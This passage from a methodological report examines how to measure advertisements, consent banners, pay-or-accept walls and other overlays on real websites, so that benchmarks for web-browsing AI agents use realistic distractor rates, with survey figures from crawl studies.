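Zhang and colleagues also count each domain once, which suits questions about sites but not about visits. Suppose a domain's visits were proportional to 1/rank, the pattern Tranco's points imitate. The top 1,000 of a million domains would then receive 52% of all visits, but a random sample of 1,000 domains would include only one of them on average. A plain random sample could therefore be worse than the top 1,000 for estimating the share of visits. A better design samples popular sites more often and weights the results by estimated traffic.

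### How large a sample

Before a survey, nobody knows how common a distractor is, which makes it hard to fix a sample size. Zhang and colleagues propose starting small and letting the data decide. The evaluator puts the whole list in random order, inspects the first 2%, and then keeps doubling the sample to 4%, 8%, 16% and so on. At each stage, x affected entries among n inspected give the estimate p = x/n. With N entries on the list, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is

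h = 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ]

The second fraction shrinks the uncertainty as the sample approaches the whole list. Sampling stops once the evaluator has found at least one affected entry, the estimate has changed by no more than 5% of its value since the previous stage, and h is no more than 5% of the estimate. The method checks h as well because two successive estimates can agree by chance even when both are imprecise.

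The researchers ran this procedure 1,000 times for each of three faults in three populations. In every case, at least 98% of the final estimates were within 5% of the true rate. The table gives the median sample size when the procedure stopped.

| Fault | Tranco top 100,000 | Tranco top 500,000 | Common Crawl, 24.8 million hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly protected cookies (23–31% of entries) | 8,000 (8%) | 20,000 (4%) | 993,000 (4%) |
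| No clickjacking protection (10–18%) | 16,000 (16%) | 20,000 (4%) | 993,000 (4%) |
| Unsafe data sharing with other sites (0.3–0.8%) | 100,000 (100%) | 320,000 (64%) | 993,000 (4%) |

For distractors, it is more practical to start with a pilot of a few hundred pages and double it as needed than to start with a percentage of the site list. Precision depends mainly on how many affected pages the sample contains, and even 2% of Common Crawl's 40 million hosts would require 800,000 browser visits.

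The 5% tolerance is also stricter than most benchmarks need. Meeting it for a distractor on 5% of page visits would take about 29,000 independently sampled visits. In the invented comparison of agents A and B, the ranking flipped when countdown advertisements reached 6.25% of visits. An evaluator who found a rate of 5% would only need a half-width below 1.25 percentage points to tell which side of 6.25% the true rate was on, which would take about 1,200 independent visits. Pages from the same site tend to resemble each other, so 1,200 pages from 100 sites would give less precision.

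### The same page for different visitors

Two visitors to the same address can meet different distractors, so the list alone doesn't define the population. The evaluator also has to fix the conditions of the visit:

- **Country.** Privacy law differs between countries, and consent banners are less common in the United States than in the European Union.
- **Device.** Some sites serve phones a separate version from another address, and a banner that fills a corner of a desktop screen may cover most of a phone's.
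- **Page depth.** An agent does most of its work on inner pages, such as search results and product pages, while many crawls stop at the landing page, where a visitor to the domain arrives.
- **Login.** Crawlers rarely have accounts, so they miss whatever a site shows only to its members and may see sign-up prompts that members never get.
- **Ad blocking.** A blocker removes many advertisements, so a survey without one overstates what its users would see.
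- **Browser profile.** Cookies from earlier visits record whether somebody has already answered a consent banner or closed a newsletter prompt.

The browser profile can matter more than anything else on this list. Suppose half of all sites show a consent banner to new visitors and store the answer. A person who is new to the site on one visit in ten would see a banner on about 5% of visits. An agent that starts every task with a clean profile is new to every site, so it would see one on about 50%. If the same agent worked in its user's own browser, with the user's cookies and logins, it would see banners about as often as the user does. The evaluator should therefore match the test profile to the one the agent will have in deployment, even if that makes the test less like human browsing.

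Some differences in what visitors see are due to chance. *Towards Realistic and Reproducible Web Crawl Measurements* (Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of online shops by Iordanou and colleagues, which found that location and the shops' own experiments explained more of the differences in what visitors saw than browsing history did. In such experiments, random groups of visitors get different versions of a page. One visit may therefore catch only one of several versions, and repeating some visits shows how much a page varies.

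### What crawlers see

Websites also treat suspected robots differently from people. In spring 2020, Jueckstock and colleagues visited the landing pages of the top 25,000 Tranco domains three times. Each time, six browsers with clean profiles opened the page almost simultaneously, two each from a university network, a home internet line and Amazon's cloud. On each network, one browser ran with the automation software's default settings and no visible window, while the other ran in a normal window and hid some of the usual signs of automation.

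On the home connection, the browser settings changed the traffic to 19% of known advertising and tracking domains by a factor of at least about 1.4. The disguised browser sent more requests to 9.8% of the domains and fewer to 8.9%, although the paper's introduction describes this as default settings missing up to 19% of such domains. The affected domains received only about 9% of the advertising and tracking requests, so the total volume may have changed by much less than 19%.

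The network made a smaller difference, but it affected at least one likely distractor. A Facebook video player, apparently for advertising, loaded on 29 sites whichever of the three networks was used. Its videos played on the home and university connections but never from the cloud, so a survey run from a data centre would have recorded no moving video on these pages.

Jueckstock and colleagues opened only landing pages, so they could not see what happens to a crawler that continues into a site. *Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) studied this on 2,000 popular sites, half from Tranco's top 10,000 and half from CrUX. It compared four ordinary crawlers, which follow links in a fixed order, with two agents that choose where to click. One agent reads the page's text and elements, and the other works from screenshots. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and were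 told to visit ten pages per site and dismiss any overlays in the way.

Sites refused all the crawlers access to a similar share of landing pages, between 5% and 8%. On sites where an ordinary Chromium crawler recorded at least six pages, it was refused on 0.2% of landing pages but 10.4% of the next five pages. The agents had no such increase. Replacing the crawler's automation software with a version that is harder to detect cut the increase from 10.1 percentage points to 1.8, so the agents' choice of links doesn't seem to explain the difference. Imitating human mouse movements had almost no effect.

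Refusals can distort a survey even if the evaluator leaves out the failed pages. The ordinary Chromium crawler was refused on 21.6% of inner pages served through Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, and on 4.3% of other inner pages. If sites behind such services carry more or fewer advertisements than the rest, the remaining pages are no longer a random sample. Reporting the failure rate for each group of sites would at least show where pages are missing.

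Sakib and colleagues also asked 26 people to browse some of the same sites. They used Chrome with cleared browsing data and other extensions switched off, so their visits resemble those of newcomers without an ad blocker. The researchers compared the tracker organisations (companies behind outside domains used for advertising, analytics and similar purposes) on pages that both a crawler and a participant had opened. The agents found 82% and 87% of the tracker organisations that participants had met, while the ordinary crawlers found 58% to 68%. But 48% to 49% of the organisations the agents recorded also appeared in the human visits, compared with 65% to 70% for the ordinary crawlers. All six crawlers had similar F1 scores, which combine the two measures, ranging from 0.61 to 0.66.

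The agents recorded more trackers partly because their visits were longer. On shared pages, the median participant's visit lasted 6.8 seconds, compared with 26.6 seconds for the page-reading agent. When Sakib and colleagues counted only trackers that had loaded within the participant's visit time, the page-reading agent's 71% excess disappeared and the screenshot agent's fell from 76% to 28%. Visit length doesn't fully explain the excess, because an ordinary crawler that stayed longer on each page recorded no additional trackers.

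The agents' handling of consent banners probably explains more. In a separate crawl of 445 sites, the page-reading agent explicitly accepted cookies 201 times and rejected them once. Within ten seconds of a confirmed consent click, an average of 9.2 new outside domains loaded scripts, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click that loaded a page. Most of the new domains were related to advertising. How an agent handles one distractor can therefore change which ones it meets next, so a survey that always rejects cookies could underestimate how many advertisements this agent would see.

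For studies of people, Sakib and colleagues recommend limiting visits to the time a person would spend and setting a fixed consent policy that matches the users. But if the goal is to sample an agent's own visits, trackers that loaded only because the agent waited or clicked "Accept" belong in the sample. The evaluator should then let the agent under test, or one with the same habits, do the browsing, because a different model, or one told to refuse cookies, could give quite different results.

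Trackers are also only a proxy for visible advertisements. An analytics script displays nothing, and one advertising company may fill five spaces on a page or none. A crawler that finds 87% of the tracker organisations could miss many of the advertisements that people saw, or record advertisements that no participant scrolled far enough to see. Measuring what might distract an agent requires examining the page as the browser displays it.

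## Measuring advertisements on real pages

### How an advertisement gets onto a page

Websites seldom store the advertisements they display. A site reserves a slot on the page and adds an advertising network's script, which runs in the visitor's browser. As Yan, Zheng and colleagues explain in *ADHERE* (2023), the script sends details of the visitor and the site to a bidding platform, which shares them with other networks and advertisers. The advertisers bid for the slot, and the winner's code loads the picture, video or text. That code may load code from another company, so the advertisement can end up inside several nested frames (pages embedded in other pages).

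All of this happens after the site's own page starts loading, and some slots stay empty until the visitor scrolls near them. A crawler that saves the page too early records an empty slot.

The result of the auction differs between visits because the bidders and the visitor's profile change. *Polls, Clickbait, and Commemorative $2 Bills* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2021) followed 745 news and media sites around the 2020 US elections. From most locations, its crawler collected a steady 5,000 or so advertisements a day. The number of political advertisements rose from under 250 a day to peaks of 450 before the November vote, then fell below 200, probably in part because Google suspended political advertising. A few visits may therefore be enough to count a site's advertisements, but sampling their content fairly can take months.

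The number of advertisements also varies with the visitor's location. For *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) visited 450 news sites from two places in the European Union and one in the United States between October 2024 and February 2025. The median number of advertising links per site was 36% lower for the American visits. The crawler accepted all cookies at every location, which may explain why European privacy law didn't make the European counts lower than the American ones. It also used a VPN, which can lead advertising platforms to hold back advertisements, so the gap may not reflect what ordinary visitors see.

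### From page code to a list of advertisements

Crawlers usually recognise advertisements with the filter lists that ad blockers use, such as EasyList. Some rules in these lists contain web addresses that serve advertising. Others describe page elements that usually hold it, for instance by a name in their code. On a page like the museum's, with its late-arriving advertisement for city tours, a crawler could proceed as follows:

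1. Compare the initial DOM with the filter rules and note any reserved slots.
2. Attach a mutation observer, a browser function that reports later changes to the DOM. It records when the city-tours box appears, and it also catches an advertisement that closes itself after a few seconds.
3. Open each frame, and any frames inside it, and apply the same rules. The slot, the frame and the picture may all match, so keep only the outermost visible box. Otherwise one advertisement counts as three.
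4. Measure the box's size and its position on the screen, and check whether anything covers it. Zeng and colleagues ignored elements less than 10 pixels wide or high, which are often invisible tracking devices.
5. Scroll down and back up, then measure again. A "sticky" advertisement keeps its place on the screen while the text moves.

In *Accessibility Issues in Ad-Driven Web Applications*, Amjad, Danish and colleagues (2024) loaded 5,000 news sites with and without the blocker uBlock Origin and attributed the difference to advertising. This method is simple, but any other change between the two visits, such as a new headline, can look like an advertisement.

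The number of advertisements counted also depends on how long the crawler waits. Papadogiannakis and colleagues waited 20 seconds after each page loaded and then scrolled to the bottom, while Amjad and colleagues waited five minutes. The page-reading agent in the study by Sakib and colleagues typically stayed on a page for less than half a minute, so a five-minute wait could add advertisements that such an agent would never see. If the crawler records when each advertisement appears, the evaluator can later exclude those that appeared after the agent would usually have left.

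### Ad density and the visible screen

A count treats a thin banner and a full-screen video alike. The Better Ads Standards, an industry list of formats that consumers in surveys found especially annoying, therefore use ad density:

ad density = summed height of advertisements / height of the main content

For mobile pages, the limit is 30%. Google's *About mobile ad experiences* defines the main content as the fully expanded article without the site's header, footer, comments or lists of related articles. PPC Land's *Coalition for Better Ads* explains that a sticky advertisement counts once and that advertisements below the main content don't count. The measurement therefore leaves out a box of sponsored links under an article, though an agent looking for the next article could easily click on one.

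The same term can also mean the share of the visible screen that advertisements occupy at a given moment, which is how the advertising company Playwire defines it. The two measures can differ widely. Imagine an article on a phone with a screen 400 pixels wide and 800 high. The main content is 6,000 pixels tall, including seven advertisements of 300 by 250 pixels, and a banner 100 pixels high stays fixed across the bottom of the screen. The density is

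(7 × 250 + 100) / 6,000 = 30.8%

which is just over the limit. When the page opens, the banner is the only advertisement in view, and it covers 12.5% of the screen. Once the reader scrolls to one of the others, the covered share is

(400 × 100 + 300 × 250) / (400 × 800) = 35.9%

A full-screen pop-up would raise it to 100%, whatever the density of the article underneath.

Screen share better describes what a screenshot-only agent sees at each step. An agent that receives the text of the whole page may get all eight advertisements at once, including those far below the visible part. For that agent, the number of advertising links and the length of their text probably matter more than height. A crawler should save the coordinates and text of every advertisement so that the evaluator can calculate whichever measure suits the agent.

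The advertisement density of a desktop page depends on how the method treats side columns, so a published figure is hard to interpret without knowing the method. Suppose an article 4,000 pixels tall has two 250-pixel advertisements in the text and three 600-pixel ones beside it. The method PPC Land describes adds up all the heights, which gives a density of 57.5%. Google's audit tool divides the page into vertical slices, which would give 12.5% for the text column and 45% for the side column.

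### Intrusive advertisements on a million sites

Yan and colleagues built a program called AdHere to find advertisements that break the Better Ads Standards. It loads the desktop version of a site in a browser without a visible window and the mobile version in a simulated phone. On the desktop, it checks the page in three phases:

- When the initial DOM is complete, AdHere looks for advertisements that make visitors wait through a countdown before the page appears.
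- Once pictures and other outside files have loaded, it looks for pop-ups and for video advertisements that play with sound.
- It then scrolls to the bottom and back, checking again for pop-ups and videos and also for large sticky advertisements.

On the simulated phone, AdHere also calculates ad density and checks for flashing images, full-screen advertisements that readers must scroll past, and countdowns that appear after they click a link.

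To test AdHere, Yan and colleagues inspected 1,000 sites by hand in July 2021, half in their desktop version and half in mobile. AdHere found 86.9% of the sites with violations (its recall), compared with 70.3% for Google's audit. Of the sites it flagged, 72.3% had a violation (its precision). The table gives the results for the main types, and the number of sites AdHere flagged among the million most popular in the Alexa ranking. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for desktop and the second for mobile.

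| Type | Recall | Precision | Sites flagged in the top million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 87.1% / 80.0% | 69.2% / 70.2% | 1,685 / 740 |
| Large sticky advertisement | 88.0% / 82.5% | 70.5% / 63.0% | over 2,800 / 1,647 |
| Density above 30% (mobile only) | 88.5% | 73.2% | 2,358 |
| Flashing animation (mobile only) | 58.5% | 100% | 1,003 |
| Video with sound | 87.5% / 83.3% | 100% / 100% | 23 / 20 |

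Some of the false alarms may come from the rule for sticky advertisements. AdHere accepts elements whose position is set to "fixed" or "absolute", but an "absolute" element normally scrolls away with the page. Comparing the element's place on the screen before and after scrolling would be a safer test.

AdHere flagged 4,601 desktop sites and 5,540 mobile ones, about half a percent of the million in each case. Pop-up advertisements appeared on 0.17% of desktop sites and 0.07% of mobile ones. These figures leave out advertisements that comply with the standards, so they don't show how common advertising is.

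These figures are probably too low even for intrusive advertisements. AdHere misses advertisements that appear only after a period of idleness or a particular series of clicks, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. It also missed flashing advertisements animated with JavaScript, and some sites treat automated browsers differently. Yan and colleagues describe measuring density against the height of the "actual page", although the standard uses the height of the main content. With the whole page as the base, adding 3,000 pixels of comments and footer to the invented phone article would lower its density from 30.8% to 20.6%, and it would pass.

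Google's audits from April to August 2019 also suggest an undercount. In every band of 100,000 ranks, at least 0.7% of the desktop sites and 1.1% of the mobile sites Google had reviewed were failing. All these rates are higher than AdHere's for the full million. But Google had reviewed only about 6% of the sites, and it may have favoured those with more advertising.

AdHere's measured error rates can't be used to correct its count for the full list of a million sites. In the hand-checked sample, AdHere flagged 175 of the 474 sites without violations, a false-alarm rate of 37%. At that rate, it would have flagged about 370,000 of the million sites even if none had broken the standards. The sample came entirely from sites that Google had audited, half of which had failed, and these probably carry far more advertising than the average site. The recall of 87% may not hold for the full list either.

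### What this means for benchmarks with constant pop-ups

AgentHijack shows a pop-up on every task, far more often than agents would meet pop-up advertisements on real pages. Even if AdHere had missed nine out of ten desktop sites with pop-ups, the true share would be only about 1.7%. If 1.7% of tasks involved such a pop-up, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's 14-point loss would shrink to about a quarter of a point.

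This calculation treats the share of sites as if it were the share of tasks. An agent that often visits lyrics or download sites might meet many more pop-ups, and one that works in a company's internal software might meet none. The low figure also includes only advertisements. Consent banners and newsletter prompts can cover a page too, so AdHere's results don't show that overlays in general are rare.

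There is also no newer count that could replace AdHere's. PPC Land reports that the standards gained two desktop and two mobile formats in January 2026, including desktop density above 50%, but gives no figures for how many sites use them. NC State's *Study Finds Flaws in Tools Used to Enforce Online Ad Standards* reports that about 10% of sites claiming to follow the Acceptable Ads Standard run advertisements that break it. That standard governs which advertisements certain blockers let through, and the 10% covers only sites that claim to comply, so the figure is not evidence that intrusive advertising has grown twentyfold.

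### Advertisements per page

Recent figures for ordinary advertising are not much better. Playwire's *State of Publisher Ad Revenue 2026* (2026) reports 113.6 billion advertisements delivered over 28.6 billion page views, or about four per view. The data cover only sites that sell advertising through Playwire, so they can't represent the web as a whole. If a slot loads a new advertisement every minute, each one may also count separately, although the visitor sees only one at a time in that slot.

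The crawls of news sites give similar averages. Zeng and colleagues collected about 5,000 advertisements a day from two pages on each of 745 sites, or 3.4 per page. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found 186,124 different advertising links in roughly 39,000 page loads, or just under five per load. But those links led to only about 11,000 different landing pages, so many probably belonged to the same advertisements, which would inflate the average. Counting repeated links only once lowers it. The three averages agree partly by luck, because they measure different things.

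Amjad and colleagues identified 99,422 advertising elements with accessibility faults on their 5,000 sites, an average of about 20 per site. This average is not the number of advertisements per site, because one advertisement can contain several of these elements.

Averages also don't show how many advertisements the most crowded pages carry. *Fewer ads drive more attention on websites*, a Media Leader article about a study that simulated the *Daily Mail* site, mentions up to 15 advertisements per page in current environments. Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members' ads* describes a much higher density on "made for advertising" sites, which exist mainly to profit from advertising, but doesn't turn this into a rate for ordinary browsing. An average of four could mean four advertisements on every page, or none on most pages and dozens on a few, and the two cases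 would test an agent very differently.

None of these sources gives a sound 2024–2026 estimate of advertisements per page or of ad density by type of site. Most of the crawls cover news sites, which researchers choose because they carry so much advertising, so their averages are a poor guide to shops, government services or travel sites. OpenSincera, a free industry database, lists ratios of advertising to content for individual publishers, which could help an evaluator choose sites with different ad densities. The evaluator would still have to crawl the kinds of pages the agent will use to estimate the actual probabilities, and should keep pages with no advertisements in the data.

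### What real advertisements contain

There is much better evidence on what advertisements look like. Zeng's *Adscraper*, an open-source crawler from the University of Washington, saves each advertisement's screenshot, link and landing page, along with the code of the surrounding page. It can click on an advertisement to learn the link while blocking the landing page from opening. It can also keep separate browsing profiles, such as one for a sports fan and one for a keen cook. One setting, "findAndCrawlPageWithAds", appears to make the crawler seek out pages that have advertisements, which is useful for building a collection but would inflate any estimate of how common advertisements are.

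The 2020–21 crawls by Zeng and colleagues collected 1,402,245 advertisements, of which 169,751 were unique. About 63% were images. The rest were "native" advertisements, which imitate the surrounding content, often as a headline with a picture. The largest topics were business software (6.7%), celebrity gossip and other clickbait (6.5%), health (5.2%) and politics (5.1%). The ten largest topics made up only 45% of the collection, so a benchmark with three or four advertisement texts would miss most of this variety.

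An evaluator who draws from this collection should weight each unique advertisement by how often it appeared, because drawing evenly would make obscure advertisements far too common. Some advertisements appeared tens of thousands of times, while the median advertiser had only three advertisements in the data set. The topics also reflect an election and the Christmas shopping season, and fact-checkers had linked 141 of the 745 sites to misinformation. The collection is better as a source of realistic designs than as a record of what people see in 2026.

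Consumer Reports' *Scaling Up Consumer Protection Research on Online Advertising* describes a newer source, the Princeton Digital Ad Observatory, which is an automatically updated archive of millions of advertisements. Crawlers with clean profiles miss much of the advertising that depends on a person's browsing history. A field study in Zeng's *Characterizing and Measuring "Bad Ads" on the Web* (2022) helps fill this gap with advertisements shown to 286 real users.

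Native advertisements deserve particular attention because an agent looking for an article could mistake one for a search result or a headline. Zeng, Kohno and Roesner (2020) found that native advertising platforms served most of the problematic advertisements on the news and misinformation sites they examined. In the newer study by Papadogiannakis and colleagues, two reviewers agreed that 157 of 1,000 randomly chosen advertisements led to "advertorials", which are sales pages made to look like articles. The automatic detector, which missed about 40% of advertorials in a separate test, found at least one on roughly a third of the news sites. But it checked up to 30 page loads per site and location, so the chance of meeting one on a single page is probably much lower. Some of these advertisements are too deceptive to count as ordinary distractors, and a benchmark should label them separately.

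Agents that rely on the accessibility tree may receive incomplete or inaccurate text for an advertisement. On one Alaskan news site, Amjad and colleagues found that a screen reader announced sponsored links as "image" instead of reading their titles. An automated comparison suggested that 27% of the advertising images in their data had text descriptions that misrepresented the picture. A test advertisement with a clear, accurate description could therefore be easier for such an agent to recognise and ignore than a real one.

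Zeng and colleagues also estimate that 18% of the advertisements they collected were unreadable, typically because a dialog such as a newsletter prompt covered them. These records are faulty for a study of advertising content, but they are evidence that advertisements and overlays often appear together. A crawler built to study distraction should therefore save the whole screen as well as the cropped advertisement.

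## Measuring consent banners and other overlays

An overlay is an element that a site draws on top of its page. A crawler can look for overlays by reading the instructions that the browser uses to decide what goes on top. One is the z-index, a number that is higher for an element that covers another. Another is a "fixed" position, which keeps elements such as sticky advertisements in place during scrolling. An ordinary menu bar may have both properties, so crawlers also check the element's text.

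### Finding an overlay

Rasaii, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cookieverse*, describe a tool called BannerClick, which finds consent banners in four steps:

1. It searches the DOM for visible elements that contain one of 80 words in 12 languages, such as "cookies", "consent" or "privacy".
2. From a match, it moves up the tree until it reaches an element with a positive z-index or a fixed position.
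3. It moves down again to the smallest element that still holds all the visible parts of the banner, such as the title, text and buttons.
4. If it finds nothing, it repeats the search inside each visible frame.

In a test on the top 1,000 sites in the Tranco ranking, 518 showed a banner. BannerClick detected 513 of them and reported four that weren't there.

*A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) reversed the order. Its crawler first lists every element with a fixed position and a z-index above 10, then keeps those that match one of 363 consent phrases. This order suits a survey of distractors better because the first list can also contain newsletter prompts and chat windows. An evaluator could keep the whole list and use other phrases to classify its elements.

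The crawler also has to search beyond the page's main DOM. *Thou Shalt Not Reject* (Rasaii, Gosain and Gasser, 2023) extended BannerClick to find pay-or-accept walls, which make visitors either accept tracking or buy a subscription. Of the 280 sites where it found a wall, 132 placed it in a frame and 76 in a shadow DOM, a separate part of the page that ordinary searches skip. A crawler that searched only the main DOM would have missed these walls, 74% of the total. An agent that reads only the main DOM might miss them too, and keep trying to click on the page underneath.

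A quicker method is to look for consent management platforms, companies that supply sites with ready-made banners. Their software contacts known servers, so a crawler can recognise it from the page's network requests. But this method detects the software even when no banner appears, and it misses sites that built their own banner. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reports requests to Google's Funding Choices on 727 of 11,364 European sites. Sites can use that service to display a consent banner or to deal with visitors who use ad blockers, and the requests don't show which.

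### What to record about each overlay

To reproduce an overlay in a test, an evaluator needs to know how it behaves as well as how often it occurs. The crawls described here recorded some of this, but mostly to check whether banners comply with privacy law.

The covered area is the share of the visible screen that the overlay occupies. The consent banner on the museum's page covers about 50%. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) ran a detector called UMBRA on about 14,000 sites. UMBRA flags a dialog if it covers more than 60% of the screen, so the museum's banner falls into the same class as a thin strip along the bottom edge. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) points out that BannerClick doesn't classify designs at all. A crawler that already has the overlay's coordinates can easily save the exact percentage.

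An overlay's area doesn't show whether it blocks clicks. A small box in the middle of the screen may come with a transparent layer that covers the whole page and catches every click. To test this, the crawler can look up which element is on top at the centre of each link and button. It should also try to scroll, because a page that accepts clicks may still not scroll. This happened on one site in the study by Rasaii, Gosain and Gasser after an ad blocker removed the wall. None of these crawls reports how many overlays block the page, although Nouwens and colleagues mention a 2020 study that separated "banner" from "barrier" designs.

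The delay before an overlay appears affects whether the agent has already started work. BannerClick checked each page when it had loaded and again after 10 and 20 seconds. It found more than 94% of its banners at the first check, so most consent banners appear early. Nouwens and colleagues waited ten seconds and simulated mouse movements, because some sites delay the banner until a visitor seems to be present. A mutation observer would give the exact delay, which neither of these methods does. The crawler should also log what happened just before the overlay appeared, such as a scroll or a click.

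The evidence on buttons is much better. In the crawl by Nouwens and colleagues, 88% of consent banners had an accept button on the first screen, 54% had a link or button for settings, and 45% had a reject button. About 9% had no option. The share of banners with a reject button ranged from 20% in Bulgaria and Slovenia to 72% in Denmark. Reject buttons were generally less conspicuous than accept buttons. A benchmark in which every banner has a clear "Reject all" button would therefore be easier than the European web for an agent that must refuse cookies.

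For legal purposes, Nouwens and colleagues counted "Close" and "Dismiss" as ways of accepting. A benchmark should record them separately from accept buttons, because Chen and colleagues found that removing the "Close" button from phone dialogs sharply reduced agents' success. UMBRA lists close buttons as a separate class.

The number of steps depends on whether the agent accepts or refuses. On the museum's page, accepting takes one click, while refusing means opening "Manage choices", perhaps changing some settings, and saving them. Refusing took more clicks than accepting, or wasn't possible, in 57% to 63% of the dialogs Singh and colleagues examined, depending on the list of sites.

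Crawlers make mistakes when they count these steps. BannerClick clicked the wrong button on 13 popular sites because it searched for the word "accept" and matched labels such as "NOT Accept". It also failed to refuse cookies on 38 sites where the visitor had to make several selections. An evaluator who drops such failures excludes some of the banners that are probably hardest for agents too, so it would be better to keep them and count the steps by hand.

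Finally, an overlay may come back after the agent has closed it. Most of these crawls can't show this because they begin each visit with a clean profile. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) describes a crawl that accepts banners on half of its sites and keeps the browser profile, but then uses that profile to visit the other half. To measure whether overlays come back, a crawler would have to revisit the same sites, once in the same session and again some days later. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the consent platform illow.io stores the visitor's choice and doesn't show its banner again. A newsletter prompt has no legal choice to store, so it may follow different rules.

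### How common consent banners are

Rasaii and colleagues (2023) crawled Tranco's top 10,000 sites from Germany in early 2022 and found a consent banner on about 47% of the sites they could reach. The *Privacy* chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, a yearly report on how websites are built, reports cookie-compliance tools on 14% of pages, based on a crawl from the United States. European privacy law may explain some of the gap, but the two studies also differ in their site lists, methods and years.

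The German crawl shows how much the method matters. Rasaii and colleagues found consent platforms on only about 13% of sites, almost three quarters lower than the share with visible banners. Both counts used the same country, site list and year. The true share with platforms was probably higher, because some platforms didn't respond to the functions the researchers used to identify them.

The choice of sites can make as much difference. Jha and colleagues tracked consent platforms over nine years using the HTTP Archive, the same US-based crawl that supplies the Web Almanac. In December 2023, they found consent platforms on 13.1% of the million most popular sites worldwide. This is close to the Almanac's 14%, but the shared crawler means it isn't independent confirmation. Among 11,819 sites with domains from countries under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the share rose from about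 5% before the law took effect in 2018 to 42% in late 2023. The crawler's location was the same for both lists, so the threefold difference comes from the choice of sites. The European sites had all been in the archive since 2015, which probably favours established organisations over newer and smaller ones.

To isolate the effect of location, researchers have to visit the same sites from several countries at once. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) compared 420 popular .com sites when visited from ten countries. Banners appeared on 73.8% of the sites from Germany and 72.9% from Spain, but on only 36.7% to 46.2% from the eight countries outside the EU. A banner appeared in every country on 119 sites and in none on 97.

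Location seems to matter less for national sites. Dimova and colleagues visited 500 sites with European country domains from EU and US addresses, and detected 73.7% of the banners from the EU and 65.0% from the US. An agent in the United States may therefore meet a banner on a German shop's .de site nearly as often as a German visitor would, but on a global .com site it would meet one much less often than that visitor.

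| Source | Date | Sites and crawler location | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasaii and colleagues | 2022 | Tranco top 10,000, Germany | Visible banners | 47% |
| Rasaii and colleagues | 2022 | Tranco top 10,000, outside the EU | Visible banners | Under 30% |
| Jha and colleagues | 2023 | Top million worldwide, US | Consent platforms | 13% |
| Jha and colleagues | 2023 | 11,819 sites on GDPR-country domains, US | Consent platforms | 42% |
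| Nouwens and colleagues | 2024 | 254,148 sites on European country domains, Denmark | Visible banners | 67% |
| Nouwens and colleagues | 2024 | The same sites, Denmark | Consent platforms | 45% |
| Web Almanac | 2025 | Pages worldwide, US | Compliance tools | 14% |
| Yu and colleagues | Published 2026 | 420 popular .com sites, Germany | Visible banners | 74% |
| Yu and colleagues | Published 2026 | The same .com sites, outside the EU | Visible banners | 37–46% |

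Nouwens and colleagues found a banner on 67% of sites. Consent platforms supplied 67% of those banners, which gives their figure of about 45% of all sites using a platform. A survey that looked only for platforms would have missed a third of the banners.

Dimova and colleagues report a much lower share for similar sites at almost the same time. Their crawler found banners on 35.7% of European sites in September 2024. But it worked from archived copies, and the banner often failed to load in them. When they checked 500 sites by hand, their method had caught only 53.2% of the banners. If it missed the same proportion everywhere, the true share would be

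35.7% / 0.532 ≈ 67%

which matches the live crawl. The match is too close not to owe something to luck, but it suggests that missed banners explain most of the difference. For a benchmark about first visits to European national sites, two thirds is therefore a reasonable starting point. The evaluator should adjust it by country, since the share ranged from 41% in Estonia to 78% in Germany. Popularity made less difference, with 74% of the top 1,000 sites in each country showing a banner and 62% of those ranked between 9,000 and 10,000.

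American figures are much harder to use. Visiting from the eastern United States, Rasaii and colleagues found banners on 22% of landing pages in a 300-site sample of the Tranco list. Singh and colleagues found dialogs on 84 of 1,459 sites with .us domains, or 6%, but most American sites use .com. They labelled banner images that UMBRA had captured, so its reported accuracy of up to 99% doesn't show how many banners it missed. These results and the 37% to 46% that Yu and colleagues found outside the EU vary so widely that an evaluator would do better to crawl the sites the agent will visit.

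Consent banners appear about as often on inner pages as on landing pages, so starting a task deep inside a site doesn't avoid them. Rasaii and colleagues found banners on 51% of landing pages and 50% of inner pages when visiting from Germany, and on 22% and 25% when visiting from the eastern United States. Their crawler started every visit with a clean profile, so the figures apply to an agent that goes directly to an inner page and hasn't answered the site's banner before. They don't measure how often an agent would see a second banner after closing the first.

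### Pay-or-accept walls

A pay-or-accept wall should be its own type in a benchmark because the agent has to accept tracking, spend its user's money or leave the site. About 90% of the walls that Rasaii, Gosain and Gasser found cost €4 a month or less, so a wrong click costs little at first, but it may start a subscription.

The crawl covered 45,222 sites, drawn from the 10,000 most popular in each of seven countries, and 280 of them (0.6%) had walls. Germany's list included 259 of these, or 2.9% of its reachable sites, and the rate was 8.5% among its top 1,000. The 2.9% applies only to sites popular in Germany, whereas a visitor there saw walls on 0.6% of all the sites. From outside the EU, the crawler found between 190 and 199 walls on the same sites, so most walls didn't depend on a European address.

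These results date from 2023 and may be too low for 2026. The 8.5% for popular German sites was already almost double the 4.7% in a study from the previous year. Nouwens and colleagues found pay buttons on 0.24% of consent banners in 2024, and on 2.28% in Germany, but their test sample contained too few pay buttons to measure how reliably the crawler detected them. The earlier studies of these walls also did not examine mobile devices, according to *To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)* (2024).

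An ad blocker in the agent's browser can also reduce the number of walls the agent meets. With an optional filter switched on, uBlock Origin removed the wall from 196 of the 280 sites, and all but two of those 196 then worked normally.

### Newsletter prompts, paywalls and chat windows

The consent crawls give no rates for newsletter prompts, chat windows, or requests to install an app or send notifications, because they use word lists to discard any overlay that doesn't mention consent. So an evaluator shouldn't assume that the 67% rate for consent banners applies to overlays in general, or that the other types are rare.

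The advertisements that Zeng and colleagues found hidden behind dialogs are only limited evidence, because they come from news and media sites in 2020 and 2021 and the estimate doesn't separate newsletter prompts from consent banners.

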